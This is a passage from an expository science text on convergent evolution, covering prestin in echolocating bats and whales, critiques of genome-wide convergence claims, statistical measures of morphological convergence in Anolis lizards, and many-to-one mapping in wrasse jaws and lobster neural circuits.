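Shared amino acids matter only if they change what the protein does. In 2014 Zhen Liu and colleagues tested some of the changes shared by bats and dolphins in cultured cells. Lee and Hiller report that two of them, N7T and I384T, altered prestin's response to voltage. (N7T means that threonine, abbreviated T, replaced asparagine, N, at position 7.)

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic and functional evidence reveals molecular insights into the origin of echolocation*, inferred the prestin sequences of extinct whales from those of living species. They synthesised the genes, put them into human kidney cells and measured how the proteins responded to voltage.

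Prestin moves electric charge partway across the cell membrane as the voltage changes. The fraction of the charge that has moved at voltage *V* follows an S-shaped curve:

fraction moved = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*V* − *V*½)/*s*))

Here *V*½ is the voltage at which half the charge has moved, and *s*, which Liu and colleagues write as 1/α, measures how gradual the curve is. The share of charge moved rises from 10% to 90% over a voltage change of about 4.4*s*.

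| Prestin tested | *s* in millivolts |
|---|---|
| Cow | 34.1 |
| Fin whale, a baleen whale that does not echolocate | 38.2 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 48.5 |
| Blainville's beaked whale | 53.2 |
| Pygmy sperm whale | 54.5 |
| Reconstructed ancestor of all whales | 38.1 |
| Reconstructed ancestor of baleen whales | 40.9 |
| Reconstructed ancestor of toothed whales | 54.2 |
| Ancestor of all whales, with two bat-like changes added | 48.7 |
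| Ancestor of toothed whales, with the same two changes reversed | 42.0 |

The ancestor of all whales had prestin like that of mammals that do not echolocate, while the ancestor of toothed whales had prestin like that of living echolocators. Liu and colleagues therefore infer that very high-frequency hearing arose in the ancestor of toothed whales. Two of the changes between these proteins, S392A and L497M, also occurred in echolocating bats. Making both changes in the older protein closes about two-thirds of the gap, and reversing them in the newer one removes about three-quarters of it.

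Lee and Hiller say that a claim of adaptive convergence in a protein should show four things: the lineages are independent, they faced a common selective pressure, the protein's function changed in a similar way, and the shared amino acids caused that change. They note that most studies lack the experiments needed to show the last two.

The link between *s* and hearing is less certain. Across nine mammals, the correlation between *s* and the frequency a species hears best was 0.77, but it fell to 0.34 and was no longer statistically significant after Liu and colleagues corrected for relatedness. They acknowledge that little is known about why a larger *s* would help an animal hear high frequencies. It is also uncertain whether selection caused the two shared changes. The probability of seeing that many by chance was less than 0.001 under one model of neutral evolution, but about 0.1 under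 another.

### The claim of convergence across the genome

In 2013 Joe Parker, Rossiter and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the genome. They sequenced four bat species, added published genomes to bring the total to 22 mammals, and compared 2,326 genes that all the groups had inherited.

They tested each amino-acid site against the accepted family tree and a deliberately false one in which dolphins and echolocating bats formed a single group. For each tree, they calculated the site's likelihood, which is the probability that a standard model of protein evolution would produce the observed amino acids on that tree.

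Suppose dolphins and echolocating bats have threonine at a site where other mammals have asparagine. This requires at least two separate changes on the true tree but only one on the false tree, in a supposed common ancestor, so the false tree gives the site a higher likelihood. The team calculated the difference between the two log-likelihoods at every site and averaged it over each gene. They treated an average that favoured the false tree as a sign of convergence in that gene.

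By this measure, 392 genes supported the tree that grouped bats with dolphins, and 824 supported another false tree that grouped only the echolocating bats together. Prestin ranked 22nd in its support for the tree with dolphins. The 21 genes linked to hearing also supported that tree more strongly, on average, than randomly chosen genes did. The team reported signatures consistent with convergence in nearly 200 genes and concluded that natural selection had commonly driven it.

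The list for bats and dolphins contained 117 genes because the cutoff was the top 5% of a ranking of 2,326 genes. Any ranking has a top 5%, so the length of the list is not evidence of convergence. Science News' *Many genes in dolphins and bats evolved in the same way* included an early objection that the method was "fundamentally incapable" of telling genes that had evolved for echolocation from genes whose changes had no noticeable effect.

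A site can also favour the false tree without any convergent change. In *Determining the Null Model for Detecting Adaptive Convergence from Genomic Data* (2015), Gregg Thomas and Matthew Hahn explain that this can result from divergent changes in the echolocators or scattered changes elsewhere in the tree. They found convergent changes in only 19 of the 117 genes in their own data. In the original team's data, 11 of the genes had convergent changes between dolphins and one branch of echolocating bats, 2 had them between dolphins and the other branch, and none had them in all three groups.

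### Cows as a control

Thomas and Hahn also counted convergent changes directly, using 6,400 genes from nine mammals. They compared a microbat (a small echolocating bat) with a dolphin, which also echolocates, and with a cow, which does not. Cows and dolphins are each other's closest relatives among the nine species, so both pairs separated at the same time.

| | Microbat and dolphin | Microbat and cow |
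|---|---|---|
| Genes with convergent changes, out of 6,400 | 1,372 | 1,951 |
| Sensory genes with convergent changes, out of 105 | 22 | 22 |
| Convergent genes with signs of positive selection in both species | 91 (6.6%) | 157 (8.1%) |

More than half of the genes with convergent changes between the bat and the dolphin, 738 of them, also had convergent changes between the bat and the cow. Pairs of species with many divergent changes also have many convergent ones, because more of their amino acids have changed. Across all pairs of the nine species, the number of divergent changes explained 88% of the variation in the number of convergent changes. The bat and the dolphin had about as many convergent changes as expected from this relationship.

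A null model of convergent evolution has to predict how many similarities would arise without the shared task. Computer simulations can estimate this, but standard models of protein evolution underestimate how often two lineages change to the same amino acid by chance. Many sites tolerate only a few amino acids, so lineages often end up with the same one. A real pair of species without the trait makes a good null model because its similarities already include this effect. Comparisons of body form and of trained neural networks also need a baseline, because some similarities can arise without a shared task.

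Chance convergence is very common. Lee and Hiller searched 14,407 proteins in 31 mammals and found that 13,330 of the proteins (about 93%) had at least one convergent change between some pair of lineages.

The two pairs had equal numbers of convergent sensory genes, although the cow pair had more convergent genes overall. Since 105 of the 6,400 genes were sensory, chance alone predicts about 23 among the bat and dolphin's 1,372 convergent genes and about 32 among the bat and cow's 1,951. Sensory genes therefore made up a larger share of the convergent genes in the echolocating pair, but only because the cow pair had fewer than chance predicts, while the bat and dolphin had almost exactly the predicted number.

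Thomas and Hahn also found that only 14 genes were convergent between the bat and the dolphin but in no other pair, and that none of the 14 had a known sensory function. This test is too strict to provide much evidence. Prestin was among the genes they examined, but it cannot be one of the 14 because it has a known role in hearing. Chance convergence is so common that a gene that matters for echolocation can easily fail the test by having an unrelated convergent change in some other pair.

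Zhengting Zou and Jianzhi Zhang published an independent reanalysis in the same journal issue. They applied the original likelihood method to echolocating bats and cows and found the same distribution of scores as for bats and dolphins. They also found no stronger convergence in the hearing-related proteins that the original team had singled out. Zhang had worked on the other 2010 study of prestin, so he was not hostile to molecular convergence. Neither reanalysis ruled out adaptive convergence in a few genes.

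A count across the whole genome could easily miss those few genes. Random variation in a count of 1,372 is at least about 37, the square root of the count, so 20 or 30 genes that had converged because of echolocation would not stand out. The cow comparison refutes the claim of widespread convergence, but it is not evidence that bats and dolphins evolved echolocation through entirely different genes.

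### Later searches for hearing genes

Liu and colleagues later looked for excess convergence in hearing genes. They compared echolocating bats with the ancestor of toothed whales and, as a control, with an equally distant lineage that does not echolocate. Across more than 7,000 genes, the ratio of convergent to divergent sites did not differ significantly between the echolocators (about 0.51) and the control (0.47). In 104 hearing genes, however, the echolocators had 34 convergent and 31 divergent sites, while the control had 16 and 33. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.036.

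This is modest evidence. The same study found that hearing genes were overrepresented among the convergent genes, but genes for sperm production, which are not thought to help whales echolocate, were more strongly overrepresented. The overrepresentation of hearing genes was also no longer significant when the team included ancestral amino acids inferred with less confidence.

Other results have been mixed. *Evolutionary Basis of High-Frequency Hearing in the Cochleae of Echolocators* reports stronger convergence among echolocators than in equally distant controls, but no overrepresentation of hearing genes. It treats the extent of molecular convergence behind echolocation as an open question.

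Two studies from 2025 found clearer signals. Allard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast reveals the shared genetic basis*, used machine learning to search 14,509 proteins for amino acids that distinguish echolocators from their close relatives. They paired a microbat with a fruit bat and a dolphin with a sheep, which removes similarities that come from shared ancestry. Their method penalises a model for every site and protein it uses, so the model keeps only those that help most to separate echolocators from non-echolocators.

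Prestin and several other hearing proteins, including TMC1, PJVK and CDH23, ranked near the top. Proteins involved in perceiving sound were heavily overrepresented among the 100 highest-ranked (corrected p < 0.0001). As a control, Allard and colleagues swapped the labels in one pair, so that the dolphin and the fruit bat counted as sharing a trait, and the excess of hearing proteins disappeared.

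The swapped labels serve the same purpose as the cow, and the result is the best statistical evidence so far that hearing genes as a group have converged. But with only two pairs, there is only one way to swap the labels, and there was no third origin on which to test the model. For C4 photosynthesis, a way of concentrating carbon dioxide that many grasses have evolved separately, the team had six pairs and could check its predictions on lineages left out of the training. The echolocation result also doesn't revive the 2013 claim, because hearing proteins can be concentrated among the top 100 without any excess across the other 14,409.

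Chen and Zou (2025), in *Detecting Convergence of Amino Acid Physicochemical Properties*, asked whether earlier studies had defined convergence too narrowly. Different amino acids can have similar effects if they are similar in size or charge. At one site in *PIEZO2*, a gene essential for ultrasonic hearing in mice, most mammals have valine, while echolocating bats mostly have glycine and toothed whales have alanine. Both replacements are smaller than valine, a similarity that a search for identical amino acids misses.

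Chen and Zou included the cow family as a control. As in the 2015 reanalysis, which Zou co-wrote, the control had more genes with excess convergence than the echolocators did. The echolocators' genes were overrepresented in 51 functional categories, none of which appeared in the control. Searches for identical amino acids or random groupings of amino acids had not found these categories. Published studies had linked many of the genes in them to hearing or vision.

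The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two lists drawn from thousands of possible categories may share none by chance. Literature searches also link genes to hearing too easily, since many genes are active somewhere in the ear or have some connection with deafness. It would help to run the same search on the cow family's genes without telling the searchers which list they had.

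The methods also give different results for individual genes. Chen and Zou used both their own method and an existing one to check seven hearing genes that earlier work had linked to echolocation. Each method identified four genes, but only two were identified by both. The existing method missed three genes, including prestin.

### Why evolution reused prestin

The evidence for convergence in prestin has held up, and there is reasonable evidence for several other hearing genes. *Parallel Evolution of Auditory Genes for Echolocation in Bats and Toothed Whales* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2012) reports parallel changes in three that help hair cells detect vibrations or pass on the signal. But convergence is the exception even among hearing genes. *From the ultrasonic to the infrared*, a review of bat senses, notes that trees built from most of these genes match the accepted family tree. The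 claim of excess convergence across the whole genome has not held up when tested against non-echolocating species.

Bats and whales both inherited prestin, along with the outer hair cells that use it, from an early mammal. A lineage under selection for better high-frequency hearing already had an amplifier, and modifying it was probably much easier than evolving another. The similar changes to prestin in bats and whales are therefore an example of parallelism. They do not show that echolocation requires a particular kind of prestin, and they may reveal as much about the mammalian ear as about echolocation.

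The inherited protein can also explain why the same amino acids changed. Lee and Hiller suggest that only a few changes may shift a protein's activity in a given direction. The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the protein, a dependence geneticists call epistasis. For example, one change in a digestive enzyme increases its activity in cows but reduces it in langurs, a group of leaf-eating monkeys. As lineages diverge, the same change becomes less likely to have the same effect. In a survey of more than 20 million pairs of branches in vertebrate gene trees, Fukushima and Pollock found that convergence becomes rarer the longer two lineages have been separated. They think epistasis probably explains this.

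If the prestins of bats and whales were still similar enough for the substitutions S392A and L497M to work in both, the shared changes show that selection had few good options for modifying this protein, but not how many it would have in an animal with a different ear. Some blind people echolocate by clicking their tongues, with ordinary human prestin, and oilbirds use clicks that humans can hear. Neither can match a bat's ability to track a moth, so anyone claiming that echolocation requires a particular structure would have to specify how precise the echolocation must be.

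C4 photosynthesis shows that a molecular change can be widely shared but unnecessary. Many C4 grasses have evolved similar changes in RuBisCO, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide. Allard and colleagues found that one C4 grass, *Alloteropsis angusta*, evolved C4 photosynthesis without key changes typical of the others.

A more direct test for echolocation would be to make many other variants of the ancestral whale prestin and see how many raise *s* as much as S392A and L497M do. If very few did, that would be good evidence that prestin itself limits the options. Testing whether echolocation needs prestin at all would require a comparison with animals that hear ultrasound without prestin.

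## Statistical tests on body form

Studies of body form rarely have a control as convenient as the cows in the echolocation studies, so biologists simulate random evolution along the real family tree and check whether the living species are more alike than the simulated ones. Unlike a list of examples, these tests can show that a resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. But one widely used measure gives positive scores to lineages that only diverged, and even a good test does not show why lineages became alike.

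### Traits on a family tree

A biologist might measure the legs, tail and toe pads of every lizard species in a group. Each species becomes a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, and similar species lie close together. Because many measurements are correlated, researchers usually condense them into a few combined axes, called principal components, that capture most of the differences among species. They then add the family tree, with branch lengths that show how long each lineage has been evolving separately.

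The ancestors at the branching points are mostly unknown, so biologists estimate their traits from those of their descendants. The standard estimate is a weighted average, in which a descendant counts for more if it has had less time to change. Suppose two lineages split 2 million years ago. A fossil from 1 million years after the split has legs 10 millimetres long, and a living species from the other lineage has legs 16 millimetres long. The fossil had half as much time to change, so it gets twice the weight, and the estimate for the common ancestor is 12 millimetres.

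An average like this always falls between the values that went into it. If every lineage in a group had evolved longer legs, the estimate of the ancestor's leg length would be too high, and measuring living species would not reveal the error. In *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data*, Castiglione, Serio and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that such estimates depend entirely on the tree, the data and the assumed model of evolution. Their software lets researchers enter a real fossil as the ancestor when they have one.

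### Random change and the pull of an optimum

The usual null model is Brownian motion, which physicists first used for particles jostled about in a fluid:

dX = σdB

Here *X* is the value of a trait, d*B* is a random step that is as likely to go up as down, and σ sets the typical size of the steps. After time *t*, the variance of the trait is σ²*t*. Two lineages that split at time zero typically differ by about σ√(2*t*), so lineages that have been apart four times as long differ by about twice as much.

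Brownian motion describes change without a consistent direction, which can include change caused by selection. If selection favours long legs in one period and short legs in the next, with no overall trend, the long-term result can look like Brownian motion. Neither rejecting Brownian motion nor failing to reject it therefore establishes whether selection acted.

The main alternative is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, which adds a pull towards an optimum θ:

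dX = α(θ − X)dt + σdB

The further a trait is from its optimum, θ, the more strongly it is pulled back, and α sets the overall strength of the pull. If α is 0.1 per million years, a lineage closes half of its remaining distance to the optimum in about 7 million years, on average. The traits of lineages with the same optimum settle around θ with a variance of σ²/(2α) instead of drifting further apart over time. If α is zero, the pull disappears and the model becomes Brownian motion.

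Biologists usually interpret θ as the form that selection favours, but the fitting software only calculates the value that best accounts for the forms the lineages ended up with. A cause other than selection could produce the same estimate if it kept drawing lineages towards the same form.

### How much resemblance chance produces

Simulated random change can produce as much convergence as real lizard skulls show. In *Is convergence surprising?*, Stayton simulated Brownian motion on family trees of different sizes and shapes, with different numbers of traits, and compared the results with measurements of real skulls, including those of plant-eating lizards that had evolved similar shapes separately.

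Part of the explanation is the number of possible pairs, which is 4,950 in a group of 100 species. Suppose that any two species have a 10% chance of matching on any one trait, and that the traits vary independently. About 495 pairs would then match on a given trait, and about 5 would match on three given traits. If researchers measured six traits, about 78 pairs would match on at least three of them.

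The calculation ignores relatedness, but it shows why measuring more traits can make convergence either harder or easier to find. A match on all the traits becomes rarer, but researchers have more chances to find a match on some of them. Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, note the second effect and add that larger and older groups should show more convergence anyway. Raw counts of convergence from groups of 400 and 40 species are therefore not comparable.

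*What does convergent evolution mean?* (2015) argues that, without null models, the long lists of examples that Conway Morris and others have used against Gould do not show that convergence is ubiquitous. That is right, but it applies mainly to resemblances in a few measurable proportions. We don't need a simulation to reject the idea that undirected drift brought together the lens, retina and iris of an octopus eye.

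### What the main measures count as convergence

Tristan Stayton also devised one of the most widely used measures, C1:

C1 = 1 − (present distance / largest past distance)

C1 measures the share of the largest past distance between two lineages that later evolution has closed. If the lineages were once as much as 10 units apart and are now 4 units apart, C1 is 0.6. The largest distance is taken between any two points in the lineages' histories, including their present positions, so C1 cannot fall below zero. To judge whether a score is unusual, researchers simulate Brownian motion on the same tree, often about 1,000 times, and record how often the simulations produce a score at least as high.

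Stayton's second measure, C5, counts how many lineages entered a chosen region of the trait space from outside. The result depends on where researchers draw the region. In *Developmental tuning of mineralization drives morphological diversity of gill cover bones*, a study of sculpins and related fish, the region enclosed 19 species that clearly had a fork-shaped gill cover bone. This is a reasonable way to count origins of a known form, but it assumes that those species belong together.

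The Wheatsheaf index measures how strong a convergence is but doesn't test whether one exists. It compares how closely the chosen species resemble one another with how much species across the whole group typically differ, and adjusts for relatedness. According to Anole Annals, a blog about *Anolis* lizards, the index is highest when the convergent species differ greatly from other species or are only distantly related to one another.

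Researchers using C1 or the Wheatsheaf index have to choose the supposedly convergent species in advance. Ingram and Mahler's *SURFACE* describes a method that needs only a family tree and the measurements. It starts with one Ornstein-Uhlenbeck optimum for the whole tree and adds new optima on the branches where they most improve the model. It then tries merging optima, and counts separate lineages as convergent if the model is better when they share one.

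SURFACE compares models using the Akaike Information Criterion, which favours a close fit and few parameters. In its basic form the criterion is 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the likelihood of the data, and lower values are better. Merging two optima in a study of four traits removes four parameters, so it lowers the criterion if the log-likelihood falls by less than 4. Two optima may merge because there are too few measurements to tell them apart, which is weaker evidence of convergence than a precise estimate that they coincide.

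Castiglione and colleagues' method, search.conv, uses the angle between species. It draws an arrow from the origin of the trait space to each species, and calculates the angle between two arrows **A** and **B** as

angle = arccos(**A**·**B** / (|**A**||**B**|))

An angle near 0° means that two species depart in the same direction from the origin, which in studies of shape is usually the average shape. An angle near 180° means that they depart in opposite directions. Under Brownian motion, angles tend to be larger between more distantly related species, so the method divides the average angle between two groups by the length of the branches separating them. It then does the same for 1,000 random pairs of species, and counts the groups as convergent if their value is lower than at least 95% of the random ones.

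Castiglione and colleagues tested their method by copying part of a simulated tree, altering it and grafting it on elsewhere, so that distant groups had similar forms. The method found 95% of these cases, with false positives in 4% to 6% of tests. But it compares species by the angle between them, which doesn't depend on how far each one lies from the origin. Species at (1,0) and (10,0) have an angle of zero between them, even though the first is almost average and the second is extreme.

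| Measure | What it counts as convergence | Must researchers choose the species first? |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Lineages closer now than at their largest past distance | Yes |
| Wheatsheaf index | Chosen species alike compared with the rest of the group, allowing for relatedness | Yes |
| SURFACE | Separate lineages that fit best with the same optimum | No |
| search.conv | A smaller angle than expected for the distance on the tree | Optional |

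Lineages can therefore be convergent by one measure and not by another. Anole Annals describes Collar and colleagues' study of moray eels, which have switched to eating hard-shelled prey 10 times. The skulls of the resulting 15 species evolved in the same general direction, towards shapes that seem suited to crushing shells. Yet these skulls vary more than those of the ancestors that ate large, evasive prey. A test based on angles could detect the common direction, but a test of whether the lineages moved closer together might show no convergence.

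### Diverging lineages with a positive score

C1 has a more serious problem, which a simple example with two traits makes clear. Two lineages start from the same ancestor and move steadily apart:

| Time | First lineage | Second lineage | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Halfway | (5, 1.5) | (5, −1.5) | 3 |
| Present | (10, 3) | (10, −3) | 6 |

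The lineages never get closer together, so a measure of how much of the gap between them has closed should not be positive. But C1 can compare one lineage's present form with the other's distant past. The distance from (10, 3) to the common ancestor at (0, 0) is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4. C1 is therefore 1 − 6/10.4, or about 0.43, which would normally mean that the lineages had closed 43% of the gap.

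The exact figure depends on whether the common ancestor counts as part of each lineage. *Analysis of Convergent Evolution*, Brightly and Stayton's manual for the software that calculates C1, starts each lineage at that ancestor. Without the ancestor, the largest distance would be about 6.7, from (10, 3) to (5, −1.5), and C1 would still be about 0.11.

If two lineages evolve in straight lines equally far from their common ancestor, C1 is positive whenever their paths are less than 60° apart. With two traits, a third of randomly chosen pairs of directions meet this condition. A positive C1 is therefore weak evidence of convergence until researchers compare it with simulations.

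In 2024 Grossnickle and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Ct1, which compares the two lineages only at the same moment. It also excludes the present from the largest past distance, so the score can be negative. In the example, the lineages are 6 apart now and their largest past distance was 3, halfway through, so Ct1 is 1 − 6/3, or −1.

C1's result for this example was not entirely wrong, because both lineages separately went from 0 to 10 in the first trait and their common ancestor lacked the high value. Biologists who define convergence as similarity that arose separately could count that change, probably as parallelism. Ct1 has the opposite weakness, because it can miss similarity that arose separately. If two populations of sticklebacks lost their armour at the same rate in separate lakes, they would look alike throughout, and there would be no narrowing gap for Ct1 to measure.

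The timing of change can also distort Ct1. Suppose two lineages start 2 units apart. One evolves a new form, which increases the distance to 10, and the other later evolves the same form, which brings it back to 2. Ct1 is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8, although the lineages are no more alike than they were at the start. A stricter version uses the largest distance from before either lineage began to change, which makes the score 0. Which score is better depends on whether convergence means evolving the same new form or becoming more alike.

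Ct1 works best for lineages that lived at about the same time. It is less suited to comparing dolphins with ichthyosaurs, because ichthyosaurs died out tens of millions of years before whales evolved.

*Evolutionary Stability of the Shark Snout* compares the openings on the underside of the head in 11 species of angel shark and 11 species of carpet shark from the family Orectolobidae. The evidence for convergence was strong. Ct1 was 0.608, and the probability of such a high score under Brownian motion was less than 0.001, so coincidence is a poor explanation. But if each group inherited its head shape from its own ancestor, the 22 species represent only two origins, which is too few to support a strong claim that the shape is necessary.

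### False positives in simulations

In *The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution, and Two New Measures*, Stayton tested his measures in simulations and reported acceptable rates of false positives and missed cases. But Grossnickle and colleagues tested the measures on a range of evolutionary scenarios and found that C1 and its related measures often identified diverging lineages as convergent.

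Both findings can be true, because an error rate applies only to the kind of evolution that was simulated. A test that uses Brownian motion to set its 5% threshold should give false positives about 5% of the time when traits evolve that way. If selection instead drives two lineages towards different but equally extreme forms, as in the example above, the error rate can be much higher.

Every measure that Grossnickle and colleagues examined, including their own, had problems with extreme forms. Lineages whose form differed greatly from the rest of their group were often more likely to score as strongly convergent. For C1, much of this bias arises because lineages that have moved far from their ancestor have a large past distance in the formula. The bias is a problem because biologists tend to notice convergence in unusual animals, such as sabre-toothed cats and legless burrowers.

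The simulations also showed that when researchers decide in advance which lineages share an optimum, an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model often fits better than simpler models even if those lineages have diverged. Suppose most species in a group have a trait value near 0, while two lineages have evolved to 6 and 18. A model that gives those two a shared optimum of 12 misses each by 6, while a model with a single optimum near 0 misses them by 6 and 18. The shared optimum fits better because both lineages differ from the other species, even though they are now 12 units apart.

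A fairer comparison would include a third model in which each lineage has its own optimum. SURFACE comes closer to this because it looks for separate shifts before trying to merge them. Grossnickle and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence because all available measures have flaws. Some studies already do this, including one on plant-eating fish that used both Ct1 and search.conv.

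### Anolis lizards on four islands

The *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico are the best-known test case. Biologists call their recurring body types ecomorphs and name them after the places where the lizards live, such as grass-bush and trunk-ground. Because biologists originally sorted the species into ecomorphs themselves, the close matches between islands could have come partly from picking pairs that looked alike. *Testing for exceptional among-island convergence in Greater Antillean Anolis*, a conference abstract by Mahler, Ingram and colleagues, raises this problem and notes that groups with many species should produce many convergent pairs by chance alone.

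Anole Annals' *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013) describes two tests that compared whole lizard faunas without using the ecomorph labels. In the first, the researchers matched each species with the most similar one on another island and averaged the differences in body form. The average was much smaller than expected by chance. In the second, they used SURFACE to estimate the optima towards which lineages had evolved. Separate lineages had shifted to the same optimum substantially more often than expected by chance.

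Mahler, Ingram and colleagues (2013), in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations*, conclude that entire faunas converged on the four islands. This is much stronger evidence than a list of matching pairs, because species without a match count against convergence of whole faunas. Anole Annals' *World Congress Of Herpetology 7* (2012) mentions that the larger islands do have some species that belong to no ecomorph. Mahler and colleagues also found that the area available to lineages affected their ability to reach new optima. A lineage may therefore not evolve a form that another lineage reached elsewhere, even if similar habitats are available.

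The resemblance also varies between body types. Using the Wheatsheaf index, Arbuckle and colleagues found particularly strong convergence in grass-bush and trunk-ground anoles. Grass-bush anoles converged most strongly in limb length, which affects how well they sprint and jump, while trunk-ground anoles converged strongly in the number of lamellae, the scales on their toe pads. According to Anole Annals, Langerhans and colleagues also found differences between islands, even among lizards of the same ecomorph.

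Anoles on the American mainland have not converged with the island species in the same way. Anole Annals asks whether their environments differ or whether they have evolved different adaptations to the same one. Different adaptations to the same environment would count directly against the idea that each microhabitat forces a particular body on an anole. If the environments differ, the idea would still stand, but only for conditions like those on the islands.

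Four islands is also a small sample. If a body type had evolved independently on all four, the lower bound on the probability of evolving it would be about 47%. If outcomes on the islands had a correlation of 0.5, the lower bound would be about 15%. Some correlation is likely because these lizards are close relatives.

### Similar forms with an unknown cause

These tests do not answer Powell and Mariscal's objection to the *Anolis* case, that all the populations started with nearly the same developmental system. Random simulations on the family tree control for coincidence, but not for a developmental system that makes some bodies easier to evolve than others. Such a bias could make lineages converge more often than Brownian motion predicts, and SURFACE could represent it as a shared optimum. Speed and Arbuckle list SURFACE as a method that assumes adaptation, so its results cannot be evidence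 that adaptation caused the convergence.

A closer resemblance does not answer the objection either. Powell and Mariscal argue that a loose similarity between animals with very different body plans, such as filter feeding or live birth, is better evidence of a repeatable outcome than a detailed similarity between animals that share their development, such as *Anolis* ecomorphs. C1 and the Wheatsheaf index measure the strength of a resemblance. The Wheatsheaf index and search.conv account for distance on the family tree, but not for shared development.

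Selection probably matched the lizards to their microhabitats, since each body type tends to appear in the same kind of place. Shared development might explain why the same few types keep appearing, but not why each tends to appear in a particular habitat. The mainland anoles also support selection as the explanation, because they belong to the same genus but did not produce the same set of forms. Shared development may still have limited the bodies available to selection, and this evidence does not show how a lizard with a different developmental system would adapt to the same twigs and trunks.

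Speed and Arbuckle suggest looking for traits that recur across many different environments, because such traits are almost certainly highly constrained. This helps find constraint, but it does not show that a task causes it. A form that appears regardless of what the animals do more likely reflects how their bodies develop. If a particular task forces a form, that form should be common among lineages that do the task and rare among close relatives that do not.

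Speed and Arbuckle warn that stasis, in which a lineage keeps the same form whatever its species do, can also be hard to distinguish from true convergence. Two distant lineages that each kept an old form would be more alike than Brownian motion predicts, even though neither had evolved a new form. Reconstructing the ancestors can help, but it relies on the same uncertain averages as the tests.

These methods also could not explain why some salamanders lost a toe. A model with a shared optimum of four toes might fit the four-toed lineages, but it would fit just as well whether the loss helped the animals or was only a by-product of having fewer cells in the limb bud.

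## Different structures that do the same job

Lineages that share a task can perform it equally well with different structures, which biologists call many-to-one mapping. *Functional Versus Morphological Diversity in Macroevolution* (Wainwright, 2007) illustrates this with a muscle that pulls on a lever, as jaw muscles do. A muscle that pulls with 8 units of force on a lever that halves the force produces a bite of 4 units. A muscle that pulls with 4 units on a lever that transmits all of the force produces the same bite.

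Bite force here depends on the muscle and on the lengths of the lever's two arms. Wainwright argues that whenever a property depends on three or more parts like this, many different combinations of those parts will produce the same result. Since most useful properties of animals depend on at least that many parts, he expects this many-to-one mapping to be very common.

### Four bars in a wrasse's jaw

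The best-studied example is the jaw of wrasses, a large family of mostly reef-dwelling fish. When a wrasse drops its lower jaw, the upper jaw swings forward. Biologists model this movement as a four-bar linkage, four stiff bars joined end to end in a loop. The suspensorium, a set of bones that connects the jaw to the skull, is the fixed bar. The lower jaw is the input bar, the maxilla in the upper jaw is the output bar, and the nasal bone links their movements.

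Kinematic transmission, or KT, measures how much of the rotation gets through:

KT = rotation of the maxilla / rotation of the lower jaw

If the lower jaw turns by 30° and the maxilla by 24°, KT is 0.8. A jaw with a higher KT moves faster but with less force. The jaws below have made-up dimensions, and each suspensorium is 10 units long. In each jaw, the angle between the lower jaw and the suspensorium opens from 75° to 105°.

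| Lower jaw | Maxilla | Nasal | KT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10.1 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 10 | 10.2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 9 | 14.1 | 0.80 |

Doubling the lower jaw and the maxilla together hardly affects KT. In the last jaw, the maxilla is longer relative to the lower jaw, which would normally reduce its rotation, but the longer nasal offsets this by changing the angles between the bars. Measured relative to the suspensorium, a jaw has three lengths that can vary, and fixing KT removes only one degree of freedom. The jaws with a KT of 0.8 therefore form a two-dimensional surface in the space of possible jaws, and a lineage can evolve along that surface without changing its KT.

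Alfaro, Bolnick and Wainwright (2004), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Complex Biomechanical Systems*, simulated jaws of this kind evolving on family trees of 500 species. Across 1,000 simulations, the correlation between the diversity of bar lengths and the diversity of KT was only about 0.5. The variety of jaw shapes therefore accounted for only a quarter of the variation in mechanical diversity, as Wainwright, Alfaro and colleagues (2005) report in *Many-to-One Mapping of Form to Function*.

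They also simulated selection for the same KT in populations that began with three different jaw shapes. All the populations reached the favoured value, but their jaws ended up alike only if they had started out alike. This is partly because selection in the simulation acted only on KT, so once a population had the right KT, no jaw shape was favoured over another.

The populations that started with different jaw shapes evolved different jaws for the same task, which shows that the task did not require one particular jaw. A biologist who saw only the populations that started out alike would find the same jaw evolving every time and might conclude that the task required it.

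Several living wrasse species have a KT of 0.8 for the maxilla but differ in the equivalent ratio for the nasal bone. Wainwright also describes a study of centrarchids, the family of freshwater fish that includes sunfish and bass. Centrarchids catch prey by suction, and researchers estimated each fish's suction capacity from its muscles, levers and mouth size, using a model they had checked against pressures measured in 45 fish. In the family's three main groups, the diversity of these anatomical measurements did not predict the diversity of suction capacity, even though the researchers had calculated the capacity from them.

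Sceptics can object that KT is only a ratio, so many jaw shapes were bound to produce the same value, and that jaws with the same KT may not be equally good at catching prey. Camarillo, Burress and Muñoz (2024), in *Four-bar Geometry is Shared among Ecologically Divergent Fish Species*, acknowledge that KT describes movement in a flat plane, whereas a wrasse's mouth expands in three dimensions. KT is related to diet in wrasses, but *Form and function of damselfish skulls* found no significant relationship in damselfish. The simulations show that many jaws transmit rotation equally well, but only measurements of feeding could show whether those jaws work equally well for feeding.

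### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

Different structures can also do the same job in nervous systems. In lobsters and crabs, a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls stomach movements. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified computer model of this circuit with one cell for each group and seven synapses, or connections through which one cell inhibits another.

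They used five versions of the first cell, five of the second and six of the third, which makes 150 combinations. They chose these versions because each behaved like the corresponding real neuron when isolated. Each of four synapses could have one of five strengths, and each of the other three could have one of six, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to control the receiving cell's voltage almost completely. That makes 135,000 sets of synapses for each combination of cells, or 20,250,000 circuits, and they simulated all of them.

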